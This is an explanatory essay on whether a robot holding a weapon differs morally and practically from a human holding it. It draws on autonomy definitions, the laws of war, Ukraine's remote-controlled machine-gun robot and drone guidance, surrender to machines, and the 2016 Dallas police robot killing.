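# Whether a robot with a weapon differs, morally and practically, from a human with the same weapon

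## What is compared when a robot and a human hold the same weapon

An armed robot is a machine that carries a weapon to its target or aims and fires it, so that nobody has to stand where the weapon is. Armies use them to guard positions, shoot down incoming missiles and strike from the air, and in 2016 the police in Dallas used one to kill a gunman. Such a machine may differ morally from a person with the same weapon, if killing is worse or harder to justify when a machine does it. It may also differ practically, by changing who dies, how often, and how many people have the means to kill.

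The cleanest comparison keeps the weapon, the target and the orders fixed and changes only the holder, meaning whoever or whatever aims and fires. For example, a soldier with a machine gun might guard a road in wartime, under orders to stop enemy fighters who come up it, and a robot might then take the soldier's place. Much of what people dislike about armed robots has nothing to do with the holder. Orders to shoot everyone who appears are criminal whether a soldier or a robot carries them out. If headquarters wrongly believes that all civilians have left the area, a human gunner starts from the same false belief.

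The test's one weakness is that changing who holds the weapon tends to change everything else. A commander may put a robot on a road where he would never risk a soldier, or put robots on fifty roads. Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that technologies make some uses easier and therefore more frequent. So it is worth comparing a single shot first, and then asking how many more shots there will be.

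### Four guns on one road

The word "robot" is too broad to be useful here. Robots are physical machines with sensors and moving parts, but very few look human, and some contain no artificial intelligence. The work that the person still does matters more. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, the official American categories are also based on the role of the human operator rather than the sophistication of the machine.

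If the soldier moves to a cellar a kilometre away and operates the gun with a screen and a joystick, it becomes a remote-controlled weapon, which a person still aims and fires from a distance. He makes all the same judgements he made at the roadside, but with less information, because a camera shows less than a person on the spot can see and hear. He is also at much less risk.

Software can also scan the picture and mark figures that look like armed men. The soldier approves or rejects each one, and after approval the gun may track the figure and time the shot. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies this as a semi-autonomous weapon, provided an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a group. By that standard, the gun is semi-autonomous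 if the soldier approves "those four men by the culvert", but not if the soldier approves "men with rifles".

The boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, from July 2026, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the swarm may then search for them one by one. The same problem arises in the road example if the four men run behind a wall and five come out.

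A supervised gun has a stop key instead of an approval key. It picks out a figure and fires unless the soldier intervenes. If he is slow, distracted or unsure, the gun shoots somebody, whereas a gun that needed his approval would not fire.

Finally, the soldier may switch the gun on and leave. Somebody has chosen the stretch of road, the hours of operation and the description of a target before anyone comes up the road. The operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in a 2026 report on the treaty talks.

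The supervised gun and the gun left by itself are both autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. Selecting a target means identifying a particular person, object or group for attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, has a similar core, though states still disagree over definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the U.S. directive within 90 days, so the American wording may change.

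Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can stop an attack. Just Security matches the first phrase roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to supervised autonomous weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, uses the terms differently. It classes a self-aiming rifle as "on the loop" even though the rifle, which decides when to shoot, works only on a target a human has selected. Because usage varies, it helps to check what a writer means by saying that a weapon "keeps a human in the loop".

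The same entry considers a sentry gun much like the one on the road. Once a commander switches it on, it fires at anything that moves in a given area until the commander switches it off. The entry concludes that the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun both selects and engages its targets, and a person cannot monitor and react at anything like its speed. That seems right for a gun that fires half a second after it detects movement, but too strong for one that shows a figure on the screen for ten seconds before it fires. How much supervision a stop key allows depends on how much time and information the operator has.

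No one can tell from the hardware alone which kind of weapon it is. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security reports that the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. A change of settings or standing orders could move the same drone from one category to the other. American policy would not rule this out in principle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The Pentagon's directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a much looser standard.

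### The rules of attack

The laws of war impose the same three rules on an attack whether a robot or a human holds the weapon. The rules are customary law, so they bind the parties to a war whether or not their governments have signed a particular treaty. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarizes them.

Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer walking up the road with a spade is not a lawful target, but he becomes one while he is using it to bury a mine in front of an army convoy.

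Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an ammunition truck stops beside a bus. The gunner must weigh the passengers' lives against the value of destroying the truck, though the two have no common unit. He must decide before firing, based on what he can foresee, so the outcome alone does not show whether he broke the rule.

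The duty of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Another rule protects people who are hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". They include anyone in the enemy's power, anyone left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A fighter on the road who throws down his rifle and raises his hands stops being a lawful target at that moment, although his uniform and face have not changed.

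None of this mentions what kind of holder is behind the gun. The duties fall on people and on the warring parties, and the U.S. Department of Defense likewise puts the duty of care on those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. With a remote-controlled gun, the soldier in the cellar can apply every rule as far as his camera allows. With a gun that attacks alone, there is nobody present to notice the raised hands or call off the burst. Either the software has to do something equivalent, or the people who set it up have to choose conditions in which the need will hardly arise, for instance by limiting the gun to armoured vehicles on a road with no other traffic. (Police work is different again. An officer who guards a road in peacetime works under domestic law, which is generally much stricter about killing.)

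Causing a death is different from being responsible for it. In every version of the example, the immediate cause is the same, a burst from the gun. But a rockfall can also cause a death, and it isn't responsible for it. Someone is responsible if they can fairly be made to answer for what happened, which normally requires some understanding of what they were doing and some control over it. A soldier who shoots a surrendering man has both. A sentry gun that does so has no guilty mind for a criminal court to examine, so either some person is responsible or no one is. Philosophers call the second possibility a responsibility gap.

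### Two starting positions

Many people start from the view that the change of holder makes no moral difference in itself, because the victim dies either way and the machine is a tool of whoever sends it. *Warfare* contains a version of this view, in which today there are only tools wielded by operators, even if the operator's part has shrunk from a physical gesture to turning on a device. It treats the person who turned the device on as a better candidate for blame than the device. There is also a practical reason to talk this way, because a commander should not be able to excuse himself by saying "the robot did it." People can hold this view and still think that machines shoot worse than soldiers. A gun that mistakes shepherds for fighters is a bad weapon, like a rifle with a bent barrel, and a commander who uses it knowing this does wrong in a familiar way.

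People on the other side reply that the soldier also decides whether to fire. He makes that decision about a particular person in front of him, who may be raising his hands. The person who sets up a gun to work alone chooses a description in advance, and the gun applies it to whoever comes along. This changes who decides and may also change who is responsible. *Warfare* concedes that it can seem unfair to blame a machine's unpredictable act on the person who switched it on. One person may also control more weapons. A soldier can fire one machine gun at a time, whereas Anduril, in a passage that Just Security quotes, speaks of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Because of concerns of this kind, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly,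 which would leave the same machine gun lawful in a soldier's hands.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters often have different machines in mind. If the gun is remote-controlled, a person still decides on each shot, can answer for it, and fires one gun at a time. The tool view fits that case well. It is harder to defend when the gun attacks on its own, because its supporters must then treat switching on a machine as close enough to shooting a person. I think the central question is how far a decision made in advance about a kind of target can stand in for a decision about a particular person.

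Armies accepted some of that substitution long before anyone talked about AI. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and the homing torpedoes of the Second World War steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself, which Just Security says arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Lawyers dealt with mines by putting duties on the people who lay them. Henckaerts lists these duties as taking particular care to limit indiscriminate effects, recording where the mines are as far as possible, and removing them or making them harmless when the fighting ends. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive and counts some "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous. Supporters of the tool view can cite all this as precedent. Their opponents can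 point out that most states have since renounced mines that target people, largely because those mines killed civilians.

The two sides argue over seven claimed differences, not all of which apply to every gun on the road. The clearest is risk to the holder, since even a remote-controlled gun takes the soldier out of the line of fire. The second is error, meaning whether machines or people more often shoot the wrong person, and whether they make the same kinds of mistake. The third is blame, or who answers for a shooting afterwards. The fourth is restraint, where the dispute is whether a holder without fear or anger would kill less, or one without pity would kill more. The fifth is dignity, because some critics hold that being killed by a machine's decision offends the victim's dignity even when the target is lawful and the aim is perfect. The sixth is access to weapons, which concerns building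 them rather than firing them, since an AI system might help someone build a weapon that they could not have built without it. The last is obedience, because a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can refuse, while a gun will fire unless somebody has designed it not to.

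## A remote-controlled machine gun on the Ukrainian front

In late 2025 a Ukrainian unit announced that one robot with a heavy machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days, with no soldier beside it. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. It carries a Browning M2, a gun that infantry have used since the 1930s. A soldier under cover some kilometres away aims and fires the gun by radio. Because a person still takes every shot, the case is a good test of the first claimed difference, risk to the holder.

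The unit, a company called NC13 in the Third Assault Brigade, is also the main source for the story. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reported it in November 2025, based on an interview that DevDroid had published with NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych. In December the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, released a video. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) and Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days* repeated the corps' statement that the Russians had failed to break through and that no Ukrainian soldier had died.

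Later accounts differ. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, Zinkevych says the robot moved between several positions on request. The article dates the mission to December, a month after the first report. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a corps spokesperson puts the robot at a single "key intersection" in the summer of 2025, although NC13 did not exist until September. The video shows the gun firing at something off camera. None of these accounts gives the number of attacks or of Russians hit, and all of them rely on the unit, its corps or the manufacturer. It is believable that one robot did a lot of shooting over six weeks, but much less certain that it held a position alone.

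### The same gun with infantry behind it

Zinkevych put the robot in positions that would normally need three to six soldiers, according to Libertatea's *Armă secretă de mărimea unei mașini de tuns iarba*. Those soldiers would have been under daily attack. He says in LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* that the Russians never hit the robot or worked out that it was there. The people who run it still face danger, though. A service crew sheltered about 4 kilometres from the line of contact, and the corps spokesperson said the operator was about 10 kilometres from the robot. Those distances are less safe than they once were because Russian drones now threaten movement deep in the Ukrainian rear, as Kirichenko (2026) describes in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*.

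A robot does not get cold or tired, but it needs ammunition, power and maintenance. This one left its post every two days so that the crew could service the gun, reload it and recharge the battery. That took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries with its own money, so the gun was away about 8% of the time, and later about 4%, not counting the drive. The published accounts do not identify who covered the ground meanwhile. The turret holds 300 rounds, which an M2 can fire in under a minute. Infantry also run short of supplies, but they can clear a jammed gun on the spot, whereas a robot with a jam or a broken track has to wait for a person or another robot to retrieve it.

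DevDroid asks between $26,000 and $29,000 for the machine. Ukraine cannot buy more soldiers, so comparing that price with the price of a soldier would be irrelevant as well as distasteful. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. The alternative to a robot there may be an empty trench. If so, the robot adds a gun to the battlefield rather than replacing an armed soldier, and attacking Russians face more fire than they otherwise would.

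It is hard to say whether the robot's operator sees better or worse than a soldier in a trench. His camera is close to the ground, but a reconnaissance drone can also show him the scene from above, a view few soldiers in a trench have. According to the corps spokesperson, aerial drones watched the intersection continuously, spotted the enemy and passed the information to the operator, who opened fire. But LBC reports that the robot worked in weather so bad that ordinary drones could not see the Russians coming. If so, the operator must often have had little more than the low camera to see with in the fog.

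Analysts doubt that robots can hold ground for long. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, likens ground robots on their own to tanks without infantry (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, *'Robots don't bleed'*). A remote-controlled gun stops only the people its camera shows. Kirichenko points out that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to go in and clear it. Ukraine's former commander in chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, accepts that robots already reduce casualties but says the technology cannot yet replace people at scale.

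A large assault in October 2026 seems to support the doubters. *Роботи замість піхоти* (Axe, 2026) reports that at least 28 armed or explosive robots crossed no man's land, and that the Russians apparently saw them from far off and stopped them, mostly with exploding drones. But the story relies on Russian sources, and Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian command had not confirmed it by 6 November.

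None of this has slowed the build-up. The defence ministry says it exceeded all its supply targets for ground robots in 2025, and the minister at the time announced 25,000 more for the first half of 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October. The great majority of these missions were supply runs.

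In April President Zelensky said that 22,000 robot missions over three months had each saved a life. That would be true only if someone would otherwise have died on every mission. Units also earn points for each mission they log and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to overcount. Even if the figures are much too high, these missions are better evidence than the 45-day story that robots save soldiers' lives, and most of the missions involve no gun.

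### What the machine does when the link fails

A remote-controlled weapon is useless without a link to its operator. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, credits Starlink satellite terminals with giving ground robots a connection that is harder to jam, but a cheap way of blocking Starlink would remove that advantage. Robots that drive themselves would not need the connection, but their navigation software still cannot handle the torn-up ground between the armies.

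Autonomy has gone further in the air, in the small exploding drones that pilots steer by live video. The link tends to fail as the drone nears its target, because portable jammers protect valuable targets within 200 to 300 metres and hills or buildings can block the signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes the remedy. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch, and software draws a box around it. One algorithm then follows the boxed object while another flies the drone towards it. Both run on a small onboard computer, so the drone can finish the attack after losing the link. One Ukrainian company makes the module for about $50 to $100.

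Bondar reports that this guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Her figures come from interviews, and several people in the Ukrainian military and in drone companies agreed on them, but the companies sell the modules and so have an interest in high figures. The improvement is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already hit with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, so guidance roughly doubles their rate. A strike counts as a success if the drone reaches the tank or trench, even if it misses the spot where a hit would destroy the target.

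A public test in 2026 offers some support for Bondar's figures. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, and the defence ministry tested modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. But three attempts are very few, and a module that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time.

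More importantly, neither figure measures distinction between combatants and civilians. If the pilot draws the box around a farmer's van by mistake and the drone flies into it, the strike still counts as a hit.

The technology has spread quickly. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Brave1 says that hits using such guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026. People still choose most of the targets. In Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a former drone operator says that a person usually picks the target and the software then tracks it, which makes the drone semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. CSIS found in 2026 that a typical strike involves three to six people, that a commander decides whether to attack, and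 that nobody has yet fielded a drone that carries out an entire strike on its own. It names the Russian V2U as the closest.

But approval is coming earlier. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases. Ukraine says that some of the drones that lost their signal followed a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when they detected a target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide a drone to an area and leave it to find the target there. A drone that did this would be an autonomous weapon. The expert warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong and endanger civilians or its own side.

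Even with the modest version, nobody can call the drone off once it has locked on and the link is dead. At 90 kilometres an hour, it covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. It will kill the man it has locked on to even if he throws down his rifle in that time.

### Surrendering to a robot

People have been surrendering to machines since at least 1991. During the Gulf War, the US Navy used small, unarmed Pioneer drones to find targets for its battleships' guns. Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, had learned that heavy shells followed the drones. When one flew over, they waved white cloth at it, and the sailors saw them on a screen.

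Surrendering to robots has become almost routine in Ukraine. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", through which a Russian soldier could arrange a time by text message, wait for a drone and follow it out of the fighting with his hands up.

Captures by ground robots are more recent and harder to verify. According to Zinkevych, two Russians surrendered in the summer of 2025 to land robots and drones whose pilot sat miles away. He claims this was a historic first, which Kottasová and colleagues call "hard to corroborate". He also says his side took the position without firing a shot, though Euromaidan Press reports that the brigade attacked it with exploding land robots. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position and that its defenders had surrendered, but he did not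 say where or when. 404 Media suggests he meant an earlier assault north of Kharkiv, but the soldiers who went in afterwards mentioned only finding corpses. Zelensky may have meant the 2025 capture, in which case the two announcements describe the same event.

To accept a surrender, whoever holds the gun has to recognise it, stop shooting, tell the person what to do and finally take him prisoner.

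An operator can see raised hands or a white cloth on a screen in decent light, but a person can only signal surrender if he knows that something is watching him. If Zinkevych is right, the Russians who faced the 45-day robot did not know it was there. Noone reports that near the town of Dobropillya, two ground robots with machine guns and three aerial drones killed a squad of five who never heard them coming. Human soldiers may also lawfully ambush an enemy without first offering a chance to surrender, but at close range they can hear a man shout that he gives up.

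A remote operator can hold fire at less personal risk than a soldier can. Some people pretend to surrender so they can get close and attack, which the laws of war forbid as perfidy. A soldier who waits to find out whether a surrender is genuine may be killed, while an operator who waits may lose a $29,000 machine. Nothing guarantees that the operator will wait, however, and a drone that has locked on to a target and lost its link cannot hold fire at all.

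A remote operator can give orders to enemy soldiers, at least in simple situations. The two Russians in 2025 followed instructions from the Ukrainians, and Ukraine has published videos on how to surrender to a drone.

Custody is much harder, because a robot with a machine gun cannot search a prisoner, tie his hands or bandage his leg. If he runs, the operator can shoot him or let him go, while a soldier could also grab him. The prisoner may also have to walk a long way through an area where both sides use drones to hunt anyone who moves. A person eventually has to receive him, just as American troops had to go to Faylaka island to collect their prisoners.

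In "Twenty Seconds to Comply" (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether it is wrong to use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. The title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a robot orders a man to drop his gun and kills him after he does. Sparrow's answer depends mainly on how much time people have to surrender. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, but few people object to shells on that ground because the target has almost no opportunity to surrender between firing and impact. By the same reasoning, a drone that flies only its last 20 seconds autonomously is no worse than a shell. The objection is stronger for a machine that hunts or waits for hours, because people may well try to surrender to it. Sparrow expects such weapons to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender.

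Recognizing surrender is hard for software because the same movement can mean different things. A man who lifts his arms may be surrendering or climbing out of a trench, and one who puts down his rifle may be reaching for a grenade.

The captures in Ukraine do not show that machines can solve this, because humans were steering. A pilot saw two men with their hands up and decided to spare them. The men surrendered to a person, with a robot in between. This does answer a cruder objection, that nobody can surrender to a robot, but it leaves Sparrow's standing. Suppose the army had put the Droid at the same intersection for the same 45 days and let software choose the targets. That would have been exactly the kind of weapon he worries about. (Who would then be to blame for killing people who had surrendered is a separate problem.)

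### Killing without risk

In "Moral Predators" (2010), a defence of remote-controlled drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that a commander should not expose a soldier to a deadly risk unless the risk helps to achieve some good aim that safer means could not achieve. If a robot can do the soldier's job, the commander may therefore be obliged to send the robot. Zinkevych makes a similar point when he says that "robots do not bleed." Armies already follow Strawser's rule when they send a robot to defuse a bomb. Strawser thinks that it also covers weapons, provided that the cause is just and the robot fights no less justly than the soldier would, but he does not extend it to machines that choose their own targets.

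Much depends on the second proviso. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst who has written about the 45-day operation, told Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live in areas where Ukrainian forces are fighting. If a soldier on the spot could tell a farmer from a fighter and an operator watching through a low-mounted camera could not, using the robot would move some of the danger from the soldier to the farmer, and Strawser's duty would no longer apply.

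The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a more basic objection in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002), three years after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without losing a soldier in combat. In war, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing to deserve it. Kahn argues that this is permitted because both sides are at risk and each is defending itself against the other. If one side faces no risk, it can't appeal to self-defence, and its killing looks more like police work, in which force is justified only against the guilty. The paradox is that every army tries to protect its soldiers, but an army that fully succeeded would lose its moral justification for killing.

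Kahn's argument fits Ukraine badly. Its drone crews are safer than infantry, but they still face serious danger because they work within a few kilometres of an enemy who also has plenty of drones. The argument also seems to rule out too much. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away may be in little danger from the men in it, and hardly anyone thinks he needs to be. People can defend others as well as themselves. A Russian soldier who storms a Ukrainian position threatens everyone behind it, even if the machine gun's operator is sitting in a cellar. At most, Kahn's objection applies to a state that kills people on another continent who threaten nobody, and it would apply just as much if that state used piloted bombers.

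Another worry is that governments may go to war more often if they can do so without losing soldiers. In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that its air operations in Libya did not need approval under the War Powers Resolution, partly because there were no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. Most of the aircraft had pilots, so the example suggests that low risk in general, rather than the use of robots in particular, may make it easier to go to war.

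Strawser replies that the same worry would count against any technology that gives one side such an advantage. Nobody proposes taking away soldiers' body armour to make politicians more careful. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because body armour does not let a government fight with hardly anyone at the front.

The war in Ukraine doesn't show whether robots make wars easier to start, because Russia started it with soldiers. It does show that casualties don't reliably stop a government from fighting. The Ukrainian defence minister told reporters in February 2026 that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre in the Donetsk region, yet the attacks continued. The worry that robots make wars easier to start is more plausible for governments whose voters can punish them for deaths. Robots may have a stronger effect on how long a war lasts, because a country running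 out of infantry can use them to keep fighting. This gives Ukraine a way to survive, but it could also let an invader short of soldiers continue its attack.

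## The robot Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016

Early on 8 July 2016, police in Dallas became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot. They steered a bomb-disposal machine towards a man who had shot five officers dead, then set off an explosive it carried. Like the machine gun in Ukraine, the robot made no decisions by itself. But police may kill only to stop a serious threat, whereas soldiers may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter simply because he is an enemy. When police kill, the person under threat is very often the officer. A threat to a robot would not justify killing in the same way, because a robot has no life to defend.

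### Four hours in a college hallway

The shooting began just before nine in the evening on 7 July, towards the end of a protest against police killings of black men. Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran who wanted revenge for such killings, murdered four Dallas police officers and a transit officer. Nine other people were wounded, according to an FBI record quoted by the Homeland Security Digital Library. Officers followed Johnson's trail of blood into El Centro College and found him on the second floor, around the corner of a hallway.

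The fullest account of what followed, by the Dallas television station WFAA (2021), relies on interviews with officers and on police video. The city released the video only after the Texas attorney general sided with the station. Almost everything known about the decision to use the robot therefore comes from the police.

When officers told Johnson to come out, he shouted "No surrender!" and fired at them. A negotiator, Larry Gordon, then talked to him for four hours according to WFAA, or about two according to The Washington Times (2016). Johnson asked how many officers he had killed, said he wanted to kill more, and claimed to have planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, thought Johnson seemed delusional, but Gordon calls him "very lucid, very sane" in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*.

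The officers had poor cover because rifle rounds passed through the plasterboard walls. Investigators later picked up 118 shell casings in that 13-metre hallway, as CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports. The tactical team considered a heavy rifle but thought it too dangerous to fire inside a college. Climbing down the building or coming through the ceiling would have put more officers at risk. They also decided against waiting, because Johnson could have charged them. They eventually proposed using the robot, and Brown approved the plan. Two students were hiding in the building throughout, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*.

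An officer drove the robot down the hallway by remote control and watched Johnson through its camera. Once it was close enough, the officer tried twice to set off the explosive, but nothing happened. As he tried a third time, a colleague triggered it with a backup. Someone, presumably on the negotiating team, had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone.

It was clear who was responsible. Brown took personal responsibility for approving the plan and said he would do the same again, as McGurty reported in *Dallas police chief defends use of robot to kill gunman* (2016). In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The prosecutor explained that every police shooting must go before a grand jury, so the referral did not imply any suspicion. The jurors published no reasons, so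 their decision sets no rule for later cases involving robots.

### When police may kill

The main American rule on when police may kill a fleeing suspect comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). In 1974 a Memphis officer shot 15-year-old Edward Garner in the back of the head as he climbed a fence after a burglary. The officer was "reasonably sure" that the boy had no weapon, but state law let police use all necessary means to stop a fleeing suspect. The Court held that killing a suspect is a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police may kill to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have good reason to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. The Court added that killing a suspect is a self-defeating way to bring him to justice, because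 he can then never be tried.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the same test of reasonableness to all force that police use in an arrest. Judges consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court told judges to consider the whole encounter, not only the moment of danger.

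The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are stricter than American law, although they do not bind American courts. They let police use firearms against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few similar emergencies, but only when milder means are not enough. Police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". American courts generally ask whether the force was reasonable and do not require police to use the mildest option that would have worked.

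The UN principles also ask governments to give police shields, helmets and bullet-proof vests so that officers need their weapons less often. A robot that goes through a door ahead of the officers can serve the same purpose.

### The same doorway with a robot in it

Suppose an officer opens a door and a man inside raises a rifle at him. The officer may shoot to save his own life. Now suppose the police send an armed, remote-controlled robot to the door while its operator sits in a van around the corner. If the man fires, he may wreck an expensive machine (Dallas paid $151,000 for its robot in 2008). But a robot is property, like a patrol car, and police may not kill a man merely to protect property.

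Whether the operator may shoot depends on who else is in danger. If a gunman is holding a hostage, the operator may shoot to protect the hostage, even though the operator himself is safe. Police snipers already do this from rooftops. In a briefing for Congress, *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, James (2016) quotes an expert who saw no fundamental ethical difference between the Dallas robot and a sniper's rifle.

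Brown defended his decision on the same ground, saying that Johnson "would have hurt more officers". He never suggested that anyone was defending the robot. The threat to others was real, because Johnson had already killed five people, was still shooting and promised to kill again.

It is harder to tell whether the police had to kill Johnson to stop the threat. The officers containing him from the hallway were in the most obvious danger. If the robot could have watched the hallway while they moved back to better cover, they would have been in less danger. But Johnson might have used the gap to break out or to find the students. WFAA's account of the options the team discussed does not mention this one, or tear gas. Either might have failed, but a police force with a robot has more alternatives to rule out before it can call a killing unavoidable.

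Suppose instead that a man with a rifle is alone in a house, the police have emptied the neighbouring buildings, and every officer is behind solid cover. He fires at the robot when it opens the front door. An officer in that doorway could lawfully shoot back, but the robot's operator may not, because the bullets threaten nobody. The operator should back the robot out or let the man destroy it.

The justification can return quickly. The man might run out towards the officers, or his shots might go through a wall into a house where people are still hiding. He might also be about to escape. Under *Garner*, police may kill a fleeing suspect who is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so American law would sometimes let the operator shoot even if nobody was in the line of fire.

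A robot also removes the excuse for many honest mistakes. An officer who sees a dark object in a man's hand may have half a second to decide whether it is a gun. If he shoots and it turns out to be a phone, a court may still find that he acted reasonably, because waiting could have killed him. A robot's operator, like a remote gunner in Ukraine, can usually hold fire until he gets a better look.

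Philosophers disagree about why self-defence justifies killing, and their answers have different consequences for robots. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that an attacker who is about to violate someone's right to life loses his own right not to be killed. If so, anybody may defend the victim, including someone with a robot. In "Killing in Self-Defense" (2009), Jonathan Quong gave a different explanation for attackers who are not to blame, such as a man in a psychotic state. He argued that the victim may kill such an attacker because each of us may give special weight to our own life. On Quong's view, the operator in the van would have a weaker case for killing a psychotic gunman than the officer at the door would, because the operator's own life is not at stake. His case would still be strong if the gunman threatened several people. This is one reason it matters whether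 Brown or Gordon was right about Johnson's state of mind.

Police could also set a robot to return fire automatically. *Katko v. Briney* (1971) dealt with a crude version of this. An Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly injured a trespasser who was looking for old jars. The state's supreme court upheld damages against the couple. They could not lawfully have shot a mere trespasser in person, so they could not use a device to do it.

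### Whether robots make police kill less or more

Supporters of police robots say that officers often shoot because they are afraid of being shot, and that a robot gives them more time. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* describes two good examples. During a nine-hour standoff in Ohio in 2014, officers used a robot to track a robbery suspect and later to spray him with tear gas, which let them enter the building safely. In San Jose in 2015, a robot brought a phone and a pizza to a man who was threatening suicide on a freeway overpass.

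The killing in Dallas may have made it harder for police to use robots to deliver phones to people barricaded inside buildings. This works only if the person trusts the robot, and anyone who knows how Johnson died has a reason to shoot at it, or at least to leave the phone alone.

Opponents worry that distance makes killing too easy. James quotes an analyst who expects force to become easier to use the further officers are from it and its consequences. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, describes a related concern that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. Officers who face no danger may also have less patience for a negotiation that lasts all night.

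There is little evidence so far for the fear that other police forces would copy Dallas. Many could have, since the Defense Department gave police 479 bomb-disposal robots between 2006 and 2014 alone. But the Policing Project says in an undated proposal for regulation that no American police force has killed with a robot since Dallas. Police there took hours to improvise their method in an extreme emergency, however. A robot with a built-in gun would be ready in seconds, and police might use it more often.

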